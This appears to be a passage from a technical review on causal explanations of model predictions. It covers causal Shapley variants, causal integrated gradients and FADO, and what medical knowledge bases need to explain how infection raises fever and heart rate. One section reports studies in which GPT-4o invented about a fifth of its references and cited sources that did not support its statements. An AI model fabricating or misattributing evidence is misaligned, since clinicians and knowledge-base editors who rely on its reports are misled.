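The two columns use the same patients, model and prediction, and differ only in the direction of the arrow. The data fit both directions equally well, so the scores depend on which one the person drawing the graph chose. Graph C, in which fever causes infection, would give fever the highest score of all, 0.330, and the user could not tell from the arithmetic that the graph is wrong. The differences are small in this example. Changing the reference from the population average to a patient with neither sign moved fever's score further, from 0.30 to 0.35.

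### Crediting orders and arrows

*Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019), by Christopher Frye, Colin Rowat and Ilya Feige, instead uses the graph to restrict the average to orders in which causes come before their effects. The method still conditions on observed values as usual. The user doesn't need a complete graph. As the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) explains, someone who knows only that one input causes the others can put it first and average over every order of the rest. For the patient with both signs, either order gives fever 0.30 and heart rate 0.15, so the method cannot distinguish graphs A, B and C.

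*cc-Shapley* points out an inconsistency in the method. A blocked artery damages heart muscle, which raises troponin. If a model predicts troponin from the other two, the artery comes first in the causal order and gets credit for everything it predicts. If a model instead diagnoses the blocked artery from muscle damage and troponin, muscle damage comes first. Troponin then adds nothing and scores zero, although a high troponin level alone is good evidence of a blocked artery.

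Other methods give credit to the arrows in the causal graph. *Shapley Flow* (2020) did this for a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. When a 30-year-old was compared with a 39-year-old, age looked unimportant under three methods that score whole inputs. Scoring the arrows showed that age raised the prediction along some paths and lowered it along others.

In *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) object that Shapley Flow treats any input with a cause in the graph as merely passing on credit from that cause. A heart can race for reasons other than fever, and heart rate should get credit for those. Their method, DAG-SHAP, intervenes on one arrow at a time, fixing the value that a cause passes to one of its effects without changing the cause's other arrows. It averages each arrow's contribution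 over the orders that respect the graph, then scores each input by adding up the averages for its outgoing arrows.

With infection treated as background, graph A divides the credit for the patient with both signs among three arrows: 0.287 for fever to the output, 0.018 for fever to heart rate, and 0.145 for heart rate to the output. Fever's total is 0.305, almost all of it from the model reading the fever entry directly. A single score for fever would not show this. Sun and colleagues compare eight methods and find that only theirs meets all four of their conditions. One condition requires credit for what an input contributes beyond what its causes passed to it, so the comparison partly reflects what they wanted a score to measure.

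### Removing collider bias

The method in *cc-Shapley* treats the input being scored differently from the inputs around it. It observes the first and intervenes on the others, which it calls the context. With *Y* as the real outcome, the contribution of input *Xⱼ* in the context *S* is

$$I_{do(S)}(X_j)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[Y\mid X_j,\,do(S)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[Y\mid do(S)\bigr]$$

and the score averages these contributions with the usual Shapley weights.

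In the breakfast example, ordinary Shapley values gave the large breakfast a score of −0.305 because it accounted for the patient's high glucose reading. If an intervention sets the glucose level, neither breakfast nor diabetes influences it, so the breakfast is no longer evidence about diabetes. The breakfast score becomes 0, and the glucose score stays at 0.160.

*cc-Shapley* proves that this holds generally. Conditioning on an observed collider can open a path between its causes, but intervening on the context removes the arrows into it, so no path opens. An input with no open path to the outcome in the graph therefore scores zero in every context.

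The drawback is that the scores no longer have to add up to the difference between the prediction and the reference. The patient who ate the large breakfast has a 0.5% chance of diabetes, well below the average of 15%. Yet the two scores are 0 and +0.160, so someone who saw only the scores would think the evidence favoured diabetes.

On the protein measurements, the method kept the slightly positive score that the protein PKC has when considered alone, which ordinary Shapley values had blurred or reversed. The theory predicts this, but the study compared the result with that score, not with an experiment that changed PKC. The data covered only eight proteins, each sorted into three levels. The method would be difficult to apply to larger problems because it fits two models for every input in every context, and the number of contexts doubles with each added input.

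### Scores for the model and scores for the world

Causal Shapley values, asymmetric Shapley values and DAG-SHAP all explain a model's output, and they use the causal graph only to work out how the inputs vary together. In the breakfast example, causal Shapley values still give breakfast a negative score, which *cc-Shapley* counts as an error. The score is wrong about diabetes but not about the model, because the model's output does fall if the breakfast entry rises while the glucose entry stays at 140.

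In 2022, Yonghan Jung and colleagues proposed do-Shapley values, which replace the model's output with the real outcome, so that *v*(*S*) = E[*Y* | do(*X_S* = *x_S*)]. These scores measure how changing the patient's temperature or heart rate would affect the infection. The scores in *cc-Shapley* also concern the real outcome, but the method treats the input being scored as observed, so they measure how strongly that input indicates the outcome. The table gives fever's score for the patient with both signs.

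| Method | What the score describes | Graph A | Graph B | Graph C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal Shapley | The model's output, if inputs respond to one another | 0.316 | 0.286 | 0.330 |
| Asymmetric Shapley | The model's output, revealing causes first | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| cc-Shapley | Evidence about the infection | 0.300 | 0.266 | 0.300 |
| do-Shapley | Effect on the infection | 0 | 0 | 0.300 |

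Only the last row would help a doctor decide whether lowering the fever will cure the patient. It is also the least informative row for diagnosis, because symptoms do not cause the disease and so score zero under any sensible graph.

Under some conditions, a test on the model does reveal causes in the world. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, consider changing one input from 0 to 1 in every record, with the other inputs fixed, and averaging the change in output. They prove that the average is non-zero for direct causes of the outcome and zero for all other inputs, as long as four things are true:

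- The model has learned the exact probabilities.
- The associations in the data match the causal graph, with no effects that happen to cancel out.
- The data include every relevant variable.
- No input is an effect of the outcome.

The last condition rules out diagnosis from symptoms, though a model that predicts next month's deaths from today's measurements could meet it. The third condition often fails. For example, if nobody recorded smoking, changing the finger colour will change a model's estimate of lung cancer risk. Cheng and colleagues accept such a substitute for the missing cause. It may be good enough for judging whether a model has picked up something real, but it would be a poor basis for treatment.

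### Causal attribution for thousands of genes

The original paper on causal Shapley values tested them on at most seven inputs, according to Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Integrated Gradients*. Their own method handles thousands. Like integrated gradients, it moves the inputs along a straight line from a neutral starting point, but it divides each input's movement into the part that its causes predict and a remainder:

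$$\text{score}_i=\int_0^1 g_i(t)\,r_i'(t)\,dt+\sum_{j}\int_0^1 g_j(t)\,s_{ij}(t)\,x_i'(t)\,dt$$

Here *t* is the fraction of the way along the line, *gᵢ* is the gradient of the model's output with respect to input *i*, and *xᵢ*′ and *rᵢ*′ are the speeds at which that input and its remainder move. The sum runs over the direct effects *j* of input *i*, and *sᵢⱼ* is how far *j* moves for each unit that *i* moves. The first term is the input's credit for its own remainder, and the second is its credit for the movement it produces in its effects. Suppose a patient's temperature is 2 °C above the starting point and the heart rate is 30 beats per minute above it. If each degree predicts ten extra beats per minute, temperature predicts 20 of the 30, so two-thirds of heart rate's credit moves to temperature. In practice, a second model learns from the data how much each cause predicts.

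Michiels and colleagues tested the method on simulated systems with 100 to 1,000 inputs and known effects. For inputs with no causes of their own, its ranking matched the true effects almost perfectly. Causal Shapley values were nearly as accurate but took hours instead of minutes. The team then simulated developing cells with about 2,400 genes and looked for the transcription factors (genes whose products switch other genes on or off) that drove the development. On a scale where a random ranking scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100, the method scored 97.8.

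They then damaged the part of the graph that connects these driving genes:

| Share of arrows changed | Removed | Reversed | False arrows added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 93.3 | 78.6 | 96.4 |
| 50% | 89.5 | 61.8 | 95.4 |
| 75% | 70.4 | 50.7 | 93.9 |

False arrows in the graph do little harm, probably because the second model learns no real dependence for them. Reversed arrows do the most harm, which is a concern because the data often don't determine an arrow's direction.

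For a test on real cells, Michiels and colleagues trained a network to recognise which blood cells had been exposed to interferon-β, a protein that helps the body fight viruses. The inputs were the activity levels of 6,941 genes. The graph came from OmniPath, a database of known molecular interactions. They removed weakly supported arrows and another 399 to break loops, which left 11,737 arrows connecting 3,792 genes. The other 3,149 genes had no arrows.

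The method ranked transcription factors that respond to interferon higher than ordinary integrated gradients or a version of SHAP did, with an enrichment score two to three times as large. It did much worse at finding genes whose activity differed between exposed and unexposed cells. Across cell types, these genes made up 34–52% of its top ten, compared with 94–100% for the other two methods. Michiels and colleagues say this is because it favours regulators near the top of the graph, whose own activity often changes little.

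That explanation is reasonable, but a method that moves credit up a graph is bound to score well on a test that rewards regulators. Also, another program inferred the list of responsive factors, rather than experiments establishing it factor by factor. The simulation partly addresses these concerns. The simulated cells passed through six different transitions, and the method ranked the right factors highly for each one, so it was not simply picking the same genes from the graph every time.

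Michiels and colleagues state that their scores are true to the data and not meant for debugging a model. An input that the model ignores can still receive credit through its effects on other inputs. The method also includes the influence of an unmeasured confounder in an input's direct score, and it may give too little credit to genes in the middle of a causal chain.

### Estimating effects without a graph

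Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, do without a supplied graph and without a model to explain. They trained a neural network to look at a table of data and estimate, for each input, how the outcome would change if someone set that input from outside:

$$\tau_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(X_i=+1)]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(X_i=-1)]}{\sigma_Y}$$

The values +1 and −1 are one standard deviation above and below the input's average, and *σ_Y* is the standard deviation of the outcome. Nobody knows these effects for most real tables, so the training used artificial tables. Flaxman and colleagues generated them from 11 families of causal systems whose equations give the true effects.

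They compared the estimates with the true effects on new artificial tabular datasets with five inputs. The table shows the correlations, alongside those for SHAP and for the best of five algorithms that first infer a causal graph.

| Kind of data | FADO | Best graph-finding algorithm | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, bell-curve noise | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Linear, other noise | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
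| Polynomial | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Hidden confounder | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| Mixed types of input | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.53 |

FADO relies on the real system resembling the ones it was trained on. Flaxman and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained version would output the average effect over all the causal systems that might have produced the table, weighted by how common they were in training and how well they fit the table. With unlimited data, this average converges to the true effect only if every system that fits the data implies the same effect. In the infection example, having a fever doesn't change the infection rate under graphs A and B, but raises it by 37.5 percentage points under graph C. If the three graphs had been equally common in training, a perfectly trained FADO would output 12.5 points (before rescaling), which is wrong under all three.

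Tests with real outcomes gave mixed results. Flaxman and colleagues took a randomised trial of marketing e-mails and added a column that was the outcome plus noise. Changing that column could not affect anything, but FADO gave it a large effect of 1.03, and SHAP also ranked it first. This mistake is worrying for diagnosis, because symptoms are also effects of the outcome. Across 124 other randomised trials, FADO's estimates for the treatment correlated at 0.85 with the trial results, compared with 0.96 for a program designed for that task. Flaxman and colleagues recommend FADO for ranking inputs but not for measuring the size of an effect.

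Its estimates are also averages over a population, so they do not show how much each factor contributed to one patient's prediction. Sun and colleagues illustrate this with a model of heart attacks. Suppose that, on average, each extra point of body mass index adds 1 percentage point of risk and each lost hour of sleep adds 2. For someone whose index is five points higher than the reference person's and who sleeps two hours less, these averages add up to 9 percentage points. If the two factors reinforce each other, the model's prediction might rise by 11, and the average effects do not determine how to split the extra 2 between them.

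### Why the data cannot supply the graph

Causal discovery algorithms try to infer a graph from associations. In the usual procedure, described in *Causal Discovery for Explainable AI* (Salgado, Kendall and Ceberio, 2026), the algorithm joins two variables if they remain associated whatever other variables it holds fixed, and then works out the direction of as many arrows as it can. The main clue to direction is a collider, a variable that two arrows point into. For example, breakfast and diabetes are unrelated in the whole population but related among patients with the same glucose reading, which happens only if both arrows point into glucose.

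Most patterns are less helpful. In the chain from blocked artery to damaged muscle to troponin, the artery and troponin are associated, but not once the algorithm holds muscle damage fixed. The same is true if both arrows are reversed, or if muscle damage causes the other two. All three graphs imply the same associations, so the algorithm can't tell which way the arrows point. It can do even less with graphs A, B and C, which join every pair of variables and so have no missing arrow to use as a clue.

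The clues also depend on assumptions. One, called faithfulness, is that variables joined by an arrow are associated. It fails in the transplant example, where neither person's marker alone predicts the complication. The widely used PC algorithm also assumes that there are no unmeasured confounders. The FCI algorithm drops this assumption and can draw a double-headed arrow where there may be a hidden common cause, but a doctor still has to find out what that cause is.

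An algorithm can miss real arrows when the sample is small. Among the 150 infected patients in the worked example, 67% of those with a fever have a fast heart rate, compared with 50% of those without. With a tenth as many records, these figures would be 6 out of 9 patients and 3 out of 6. Chance easily produces a difference like that, so an algorithm would probably leave out the arrow between fever and fast heart rate. More variables also mean more tests and more chances of error. In the comparison by Flaxman and colleagues, the PC algorithm's correlation with the true effects fell from 0.47 with five inputs to 0.16 with thirteen.

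Even repeated runs of the same program on the same data can produce different graphs. To build a second gene network for checking their results, Michiels and colleagues ran a program with a random element ten times on the same cells. It proposed 74,426 links in at least one run, but only 19,055 in all ten.

An inferred graph is also hard to check without experiments. Salgado and colleagues inferred one from the records of 891 passengers on the *Titanic* and found that sex, ticket class and age were central to survival. They were somewhat reassured that SHAP ranked the same three inputs highest. But SHAP would rank them highly whether they affected survival or were only associated with it, so the agreement does not support the directions of the graph's arrows.

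### What an arrow leaves out

Suppose doctors have settled on graph A by experiment. Its arrow from fever to heart rate would look the same whether warm blood acted on the heart's pacemaker directly or through the nerves, and whether each degree added one beat a minute or ten. The equations in a full structural causal model give the number of beats, but they need not include the pacemaker.

The graph does not show timing either. Paracetamol usually starts to lower a fever within about an hour, while an antibiotic may take days, but the graph would show each with an arrow or two leading to temperature. Feedback is even harder to draw. Shivering warms the body, and the warmth then stops the shivering, but a graph without loops can represent this only by using a separate copy of each variable for each moment.

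Finally, an arrow does not show when a cause fails to have its usual effect. A patient who takes beta blockers, drugs that slow the heart, may have a high fever and a pulse of 80. Adding an arrow from beta blockers to heart rate would not show whether the drug lowers every pulse by the same amount or blunts the response to fever in particular. A doctor who knows that the drug blunts this response will not take the normal pulse as a sign that the patient is only mildly ill.

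## What must a knowledge base contain to explain how a cause works?

A causal graph leaves out facts that a program needs to explain how a cause works. The program has to get them from a knowledge base, a store of domain facts that it can search and reason over. MYCIN's rules and XPLAIN's causal facts were early examples. Infection is a good case for working out what a knowledge base needs, because physiologists understand fairly well why it raises temperature and heart rate.

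### How an infection raises the temperature

Immune signals that lead to a fever, including interleukin-1 and tumour necrosis factor alpha, cause the cells lining the brain's blood vessels to make prostaglandin E2. *Central regulation of brown adipose tissue thermogenesis and energy homeostasis* describes the next steps. Prostaglandin E2 attaches to a receptor called EP3 on neurons in the preoptic area of the hypothalamus. In a healthy body, these neurons constantly hold back the nerves that make the body produce heat and narrow the blood vessels in the skin. Prostaglandin E2 probably makes the neurons less active. With the nerves no longer held back, the body produces more heat and loses less of it through the skin.

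Doctors usually summarise these steps as a rise in the set point, the temperature the body tries to maintain. *A primary healthcare approach to children with fever* uses the set point to distinguish fever from overheating. In a fever, the set point goes up and the body works to reach it. In heatstroke, the body's temperature goes above the set point because it can't get rid of heat fast enough. Paracetamol acts on the prostaglandin step, so there is no reason to expect it to cool a patient with heatstroke.

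Experiments support several of these steps separately. According to *Neural Mechanisms of Inflammation-Induced Fever*, signalling proteins made in the brain do not cause fever unless prostaglandin E2 production also rises. In animals that cannot develop a fever, restoring prostaglandin production only in the preoptic area brings back a temperature response to bacterial toxin.

Prostaglandin E2 has four known receptors, and researchers long disagreed about which of them fever requires. Kugelberg, Erkstam and colleagues (2026), in *EP3 is the only prostaglandin E receptor required for lipopolysaccharide-induced fever*, compared mice that each lacked one of the four. They injected a toxin from bacterial cell walls through a catheter already in place, because handling a mouse can raise its temperature. Mice without EP1 or EP2, or without EP4 in the nervous system, developed a normal fever. Mice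 without EP3 developed no fever, and their temperature fell straight after the injection. The toxin therefore seems to have both a warming and a cooling effect, and the warming effect is normally stronger.

Earlier studies had implicated EP1 and EP4 in fever, partly because drugs that activate these receptors can raise body temperature when injected into the brain. Kugelberg and colleagues object that such drugs also affect other receptors, and that fever may not depend on a receptor even if activating it can raise body temperature.

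A healthy person whose body temperature reached 39 °C on a hot day would sweat, and the blood vessels in their skin would widen. During a fever, something must suppress these responses. *Prostaglandin E2 production in the brainstem parabrachial nucleus facilitates the febrile response* (Blomqvist, 2024) describes new evidence that prostaglandin E2 also acts on a brainstem relay that carries temperature signals from the spinal cord to the hypothalamus.

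### How an infection speeds up the heart

Between beats, the voltage across the heart's pacemaker cells rises slowly until the cells fire. Warming the heart makes the voltage rise faster, so the next beat comes sooner. *Cerebrovascular regulation during heat stress* (Ito and Shibasaki, 2026) reports that heart rate rises by about 7 beats a minute for each degree Celsius of warming, even when the nervous system's control of the heart is blocked.

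Their review is about people warmed from outside, for example by a suit with hot water running through it. Warming people this way is an intervention on temperature, so it gives much better evidence for an arrow from temperature to heart rate than a table of patients' readings could. But not all of the findings apply to fever. When people are warmed from outside, the vessels in their skin widen and receive about half of the heart's increased output, whereas in a rising fever these vessels narrow.

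Hospital records give a similar figure for the heart. *Relationship between body temperature and heart rate in adults and children* (2020) used a survey representing about 123 million adult visits to US emergency departments. Heart rate was 7.2 beats a minute higher for each extra degree (95% confidence interval 6.2 to 8.3). At one large hospital, the figure was 10.4 after adjusting for age and sex. In *The relationship between body temperature, heart rate and respiratory rate* (2015), Jensen and Brabrand also found an increase of 7.2 beats a minute per degree among 4,493 patients at a Danish hospital.

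These figures are associations, so they may include effects of the infection unrelated to temperature. When Jensen and Brabrand adjusted for age, oxygen level and blood pressure, their figure fell to 6.4.

One such effect is the response to low blood pressure. *Landiolol in patients with septic shock resident in an intensive care unit*, the plan for a trial of a beta blocker, adds that in severe infections the smallest blood vessels also leak, so even less blood returns to the heart. Baroreceptors, which are pressure sensors in the walls of large arteries, detect the drop and trigger the faster pulse. In most patients the heart slows again soon after doctors give fluids, which fits this account.

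The baroreceptors are probably only part of the explanation. *The autonomic nervous system in septic shock* reports an experiment on rats in which cutting the nerves from the baroreceptors barely changed how the nerves that supply the kidneys responded to bacterial toxin. That response was closely related to the rise in heart rate. An infection must therefore also be able to activate the kidney nerves without the baroreceptors.

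Knowing the size of each effect helps a doctor judge how much of a fast pulse still needs explaining. Suppose a patient's temperature has risen from 37 °C to 39 °C and their heart rate from 75 to 120 beats per minute. At 7 beats per degree, the fever accounts for about 14 of the 45 extra beats, and the doctor should look for a cause of the other 31, such as lost fluid. Jensen and Brabrand note that the most widely cited study, from 1951, gave 14.7 beats per degree. With that figure, the fever would seem to account for 29 of the extra beats, and the doctor might miss dehydration.

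### What an entry needs

For this case, a knowledge base would need an entry for each link in the chain, containing:

- **The two things related, described precisely.** "Prostaglandin receptor" is too vague, because removing EP3 prevents fever and removing EP2 does not.
- **The activity.** "Attaches to", "quiets" and "narrows" describe steps in a mechanism, whereas "affects" does not.
- **Direction and sign.** A program can multiply the signs along a chain. Prostaglandin E2 quiets neurons that hold back heat production, and two minuses make a plus.
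- **Size.** The entry should give units, and it should record whether the figure comes from an intervention or from observation.
- **Delay.** In the normal mice, the temperature peaked about 20 minutes after the injection, dipped at about 60 minutes and rose again in later phases, so one number may not be enough.
- **Conditions and exceptions.** Warmth widens the vessels in the skin, except while a fever is rising.
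- **Rival causes.** Heatstroke also raises the temperature, but needs different treatment.
- **Evidence and its strength.** The receptor experiment was well controlled, but its subjects were mice.

The evidence field keeps a program from treating every number as equally reliable. For example, a 2025 review of patients in hospital with bacterial infections, *Is age associated with different vital signs in adults*, found that those aged 65 or over were 11% less likely than younger adults to have a fever and 18% less likely to have a fast pulse. Age therefore belongs among the conditions, but the entry should also record that 129 of the review's 132 studies were at high risk of bias.

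A complete entry for the link from temperature to heart rate might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Cause | Core body temperature |
| Effect | Heart rate |
| Activity | Warmth steepens the voltage drift in pacemaker cells, so they fire sooner |
| Direction and sign | From temperature to heart rate; a higher temperature raises it |
| Size | About 7 beats a minute per °C in adults; 9.9 to 14.1 in children with acute infections |
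| Delay | Short, once the heart itself has warmed |
| Conditions | The heart's natural pacemaker sets the rhythm |
| Exceptions | An artificial pacemaker may hold the rate steady; in typhoid and some other infections, the pulse is often slower than expected, for unknown reasons |
| Drugs | Beta blockers slow the pulse but should leave much of the direct effect of warmth; paracetamol should slow the pulse by lowering the fever |
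| Rival causes of a fast pulse | Low blood volume, pain, anxiety, exertion, anaemia, an overactive thyroid, adrenaline |
| Evidence | Strong for the direction, from heating experiments (Ito and Shibasaki); moderate for the size in patients, from hospital records (Jensen and Brabrand) |
| Last checked | December 2026 |

The figure for children comes from *Deriving temperature and age appropriate heart rate centiles for children*. The line on beta blockers follows from the mechanism. These drugs block the action of adrenaline and related signals on the heart, but warmth speeds up the pacemaker without those signals. A beta blocker should therefore mainly reduce the part of a fast pulse that is a response to low blood pressure, and so hide a sign of it.

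### What existing resources contain

Medicine already has very large stores of coded knowledge. Most of them exist to name things consistently, and contain little about causes.

SNOMED CT is a medical terminology used in over 80 countries. *A harmonized SNOMED Clinical Terms components quality assurance framework* (Lee, Minshall and Lau, 2026) reports that SNOMED CT had more than 378,000 concepts and 1.33 million relationships in December 2025. Many relationships only place a concept under a broader one, such as "broken thigh bone" under "broken bone". *Formalizing biomedical concepts from textual definitions* counted 48,076 statements of other kinds about diseases in an earlier version of the terminology. About 85% used just three relations, which give the body part, the tissue change and the causative agent, such as a bacterium.

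SNOMED CT has a general causal relation, "due to". It also has "associated with", which, as *Dione* explains, neither asserts nor excludes a causal link. *Dione* used SNOMED CT relationships to define the diagnoses in a US coding system. Its definitions used the relationship for body part 10,812 times, the one for causative agent 1,701 times and "due to" only 504 times. SNOMED CT records that a certain bacterium causes a certain pneumonia, but not how the pneumonia raises the patient's temperature.

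Resnick, Hitt and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Relations*, identified 38 relations that US veterans' hospitals needed for decision support and that were not fully present in SNOMED CT. They include "increases", "delays", "suppresses" and "exacerbates", with examples such as "*Streptococcus pneumoniae* increases body temperature" and "adrenaline increases heart rate". The new relations supply a direction and a sign, but each statement still links a cause directly to an effect, without giving the steps between them, the size of the effect or the conditions under which it occurs.

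The Human Phenotype Ontology has more than 18,000 terms for signs and symptoms and links them to diseases, mostly rare inherited ones. It often records how common a sign is in a disease, which is useful for diagnosis, but it does not record why the disease produces that sign.

Resources for molecular biology come closer to describing mechanisms. Reactome, which experts compile by hand, describes roughly 15,000 human reactions, with the inputs, outputs and regulators of each. It includes the production of prostaglandin E2 and its binding to EP3. GO-CAM, part of the Gene Ontology project, links the activities of molecules with signed causal relations and gives evidence for each link. Both resources mainly cover events in and between cells, and neither is designed to follow a signal from the hypothalamus to the skin or to estimate a pulse.

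OmniPath combines more than a hundred molecular databases and often records whether one molecule stimulates or inhibits another. But it is far from complete. In the graph that Michiels and colleagues took from it, 45% of the genes had no arrow.

Literature mining provides much broader coverage. SemMedDB contains about 130 million statements extracted from the abstracts of medical papers by SemRep, a program that recognises relations such as "causes", "affects" and "treats". Halil Kilicoglu and colleagues tested SemRep in *Broad-coverage biomedical relation extraction with SemRep* (2020). Even under their more lenient scoring, only 69% of the statements it extracted were correct, and it found only 42% of those it should have found.

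Such errors add up when an explanation has several steps. If each link had a 69% chance of being correct, independently of the others, a chain of five would be entirely correct only 16% of the time (0.69⁵). Requiring several papers to support each link would help, though papers often repeat one another's mistakes. Even a correctly extracted statement may come from a study of rats, or from a sentence about what the researchers expected to find.

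Physiological simulations are the only resources here designed to calculate the sizes and delays of effects across the whole body. In *A Whole-Body Mathematical Model of Sepsis Progression and Treatment*, McDaniel, Keller and colleagues (2019) added sepsis to BioGears, an open-source virtual patient. Their 23 equations describe how bacteria, immune cells and signalling proteins change over time. As tissue damage builds up, fluid leaks from the blood vessels, blood pressure tends to drop and the simulated baroreceptors speed up the heart. When they gave the virtual patient a litre of saline, its heart rate dropped slightly.

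BioGears handles fever much less well. The sepsis model calculates the rise in temperature as

$$E=\frac{E_{\max}\,D}{E_{50}+D}$$

where *D* is the tissue damage, from 0 to 1, *E*_max is the largest possible rise, and *E*₅₀ is the damage at which the rise reaches half that size. McDaniel and colleagues chose the curve to match the usual signs of sepsis. It has no prostaglandin step, so it can't explain why paracetamol lowers the temperature. Their outline of the model also has no link from temperature to heart rate. In their simulations the temperature even went up in the virtual patient without an infection, which they attribute to a probable flaw in how BioGears sets its target temperature.

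| Resource | Where the fever chain breaks | Sign | Size and delay | Evidence attached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNOMED CT | Between infection and fever | Rarely | No | No |
| Human Phenotype Ontology | Lists fever as a sign, with no steps | No | Only how common a sign is | Yes |
| Reactome and GO-CAM | After prostaglandin E2 acts on the neuron | Yes | No | Yes |
| OmniPath | After the signals between molecules | Often | No | Yes |
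| SemMedDB | Anywhere, because links may be missing or false | Sometimes | No | The source sentence |
| BioGears | Between immune signals and fever, and between fever and heart rate | Yes | Yes | Published values, some adjusted to fit |

Joining these resources would cover more of the chain. Reactome could supply the prostaglandin step, and BioGears could supply the response to low blood pressure. The nerve pathway from the hypothalamus to the skin and the effect of warmth on the pacemaker would still be missing. Physiologists have described both, but someone would have to write the entries.

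### Language models as a source

In seconds, a current language model can describe the whole chain from bacteria to a fast pulse, including the nerve pathway. Language models also do well on simple questions about cause and effect. In *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023), Emre Kıcıman and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of variables, such as altitude and temperature, and asked which one causes the other. GPT-4 was right 97% of the time. The pairs had been public for years, so it may have seen some of the answers in training. The test also covered only the direction of causation, which is one field of a knowledge base entry.

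Language models have been weaker at supplying evidence. In a 2025 study of citation fabrication, Jake Linardon and colleagues had GPT-4o write six literature reviews on mental health. Of its 176 references, 20% did not exist, and 45% of the real ones contained errors. Invented references made up 6% of the total for depression, a heavily studied condition, but 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder. This is a problem for anyone building a knowledge base, because help is most useful on subjects few people have written about.

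A real reference can also fail to support the claim. In *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (2025), Kevin Wu and colleagues found that even when GPT-4o could search the web, the sources it cited did not support about 30% of its individual statements. Newer models are much more capable and probably have lower error rates. But a knowledge base stores its entries for years, and other programs reason from them, so even a small error rate matters.

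Better recall would not solve every problem, because the medical literature itself contains outdated figures. *Relative Bradycardia in a 61-Year-Old Male With Anaplasmosis*, a case report from October 2025, gives the expected rise in heart rate as 8 to 10 beats a minute for each degree Fahrenheit above 101 °F. That is 14 to 18 beats per degree Celsius, about twice the rise measured in the studies of emergency patients. A language model could repeat this incorrect figure and cite a real, recent paper for it.

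Using a language model to draft entries makes more sense than treating it as the knowledge base. For each field, the model can propose a value and a supporting passage, which a person or a second program can check. A separate knowledge base is also easier to update. When Kugelberg and colleagues published their mouse results in September 2026, an editor could have changed the entry on prostaglandin receptors the same day, whereas a model trained earlier would need to look the paper up.

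### Disputed, outdated and missing knowledge

Even the textbook account of fever is in dispute. *Parental management of childhood fever and associated factors*, a review from September 2026, calls the idea of a thermostat in the hypothalamus unhelpful. Temperature varies across the body, and in one model several independent control loops regulate it, with no single controller. A thermostat with a set point may still be a good enough explanation for a parent, so an entry could keep it and mark it as a simplification.

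Experts also disagree about whether prostaglandin E2 is always necessary for fever. Kugelberg and colleagues regard neurons with the EP3 receptor as the final common pathway for fever from inflammation. *Autonomic regulation of brown adipose tissue thermogenesis in health and disease* lists two immune signals, macrophage inflammatory protein-1 and interleukin-8, that can cause fever without prostaglandin E2. The mouse experiment used only one bacterial toxin, so it does not rule out these exceptions. A knowledge base should be able to store both claims with their evidence, instead of making an editor pick one.

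A knowledge base must keep a history of its outdated entries. SNOMED CT keeps such a history for its concepts, and Lee and colleagues count 9,041 withdrawn as outdated, 2,545 as erroneous and 32,800 as ambiguous. But SNOMED CT represents causal claims as relationships, and it does not record why relationships are withdrawn. A program that had relied on a withdrawn "due to" link could not find out whether the link was removed because it was false or because an editor had reorganised that part of the terminology.

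An outdated number can also distort other entries. Doctors have long taught that typhoid and certain other infections produce relative bradycardia, a pulse slower than expected for the fever. Matono, Kutsuna and colleagues (2017), in *Role of classic signs as diagnostic predictors for enteric fever*, compared 40 travellers who had typhoid or the similar paratyphoid with 120 who had other fevers. They counted a pulse as slow if it was below a standard threshold, which rises from 110 beats per minute at 38.3 °C to 150 at 41.1 °C, or about 14 beats per minute for each degree.

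By this rule, 88% of the patients with typhoid or paratyphoid had a slow pulse, but so did 51% of the others. The emergency patients in the US study averaged 93 beats a minute at 36.9 °C. Adding 7.2 beats per degree gives 103 at 38.3 °C, so the rule would count a typical patient as having a slow pulse. In *Relative bradycardia in patients with COVID-19*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2022) found a slow pulse in 60.6% of feverish patients. They counted a pulse as slow if it rose by less than 10 beats per degree. If the usual rise is about 7, most patients with any infection might meet that definition.

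Matono and colleagues applied the same rule to both groups, so the difference between 88% and 51% remains. The association with typhoid and paratyphoid looks real, though it comes from one hospital in Tokyo. Nobody has fully explained it. The report on a man with anaplasmosis, a tick-borne infection, whose pulse was 88 at 39.4 °C, states that the mechanisms are not fully understood. An entry for such a link should have "unknown" in its activity field. If the format required a mechanism, an editor would have to omit a useful fact or guess, and a language model filling in the form might supply a plausible mechanism that no experiment supports.

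Sometimes even the existence of a causal link is uncertain. In sepsis, a persistently fast heart rate is associated with worse outcomes. According to the rationale for the landiolol trial, the fast rate may only reflect how ill the patient is, or it may itself do harm that a beta blocker could prevent. Until trials establish whether it does harm, the entry should record an association and mark its causal status as unresolved.

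Gaps in a knowledge base are a particular problem for a program that turns it into a causal graph. A missing arrow in the graph means that one thing has no direct effect on another, but a missing entry in the knowledge base may only mean that nobody has studied the question or that no editor has added the answer. A knowledge base should therefore include negative results. For example, the finding that mice without EP1 develop a normal fever gives the program a reason to leave out an arrow from EP1 to fever.

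## How are a model's inputs matched to entries in a knowledge base?

A knowledge base may have a complete entry on how a fever speeds up the heart, but a program can use it only after establishing that the model's input column "temp" holds body temperatures and that a value of 38.9 is a fever. This matching takes several steps, and each can go wrong.

Suppose a 70-year-old hospital patient has temperatures of 37.2, 38.1 and 38.9 °C at 8 am, noon and 4 pm, and heart rates of 84, 101 and 118 beats a minute. At 4 pm, the hypothetical model outputs 0.60, and the Shapley values are 0.35 for fever and 0.20 for fast heart rate, relative to a patient with neither sign. The table shows what each step of the mapping should produce.

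| Step | Temperature | Heart rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Variable, unit and place | Oral temperature in °C (LOINC 8331-1) | Heart rate in beats a minute (LOINC 8867-4) |
| 2. Finding | Fever, 2.5 °C above this patient's usual 36.4 °C | Fast for an adult at rest |
| 3. Time and trend | Above 38.0 °C since about noon, rising 0.2 °C an hour | Up 34 beats in eight hours |
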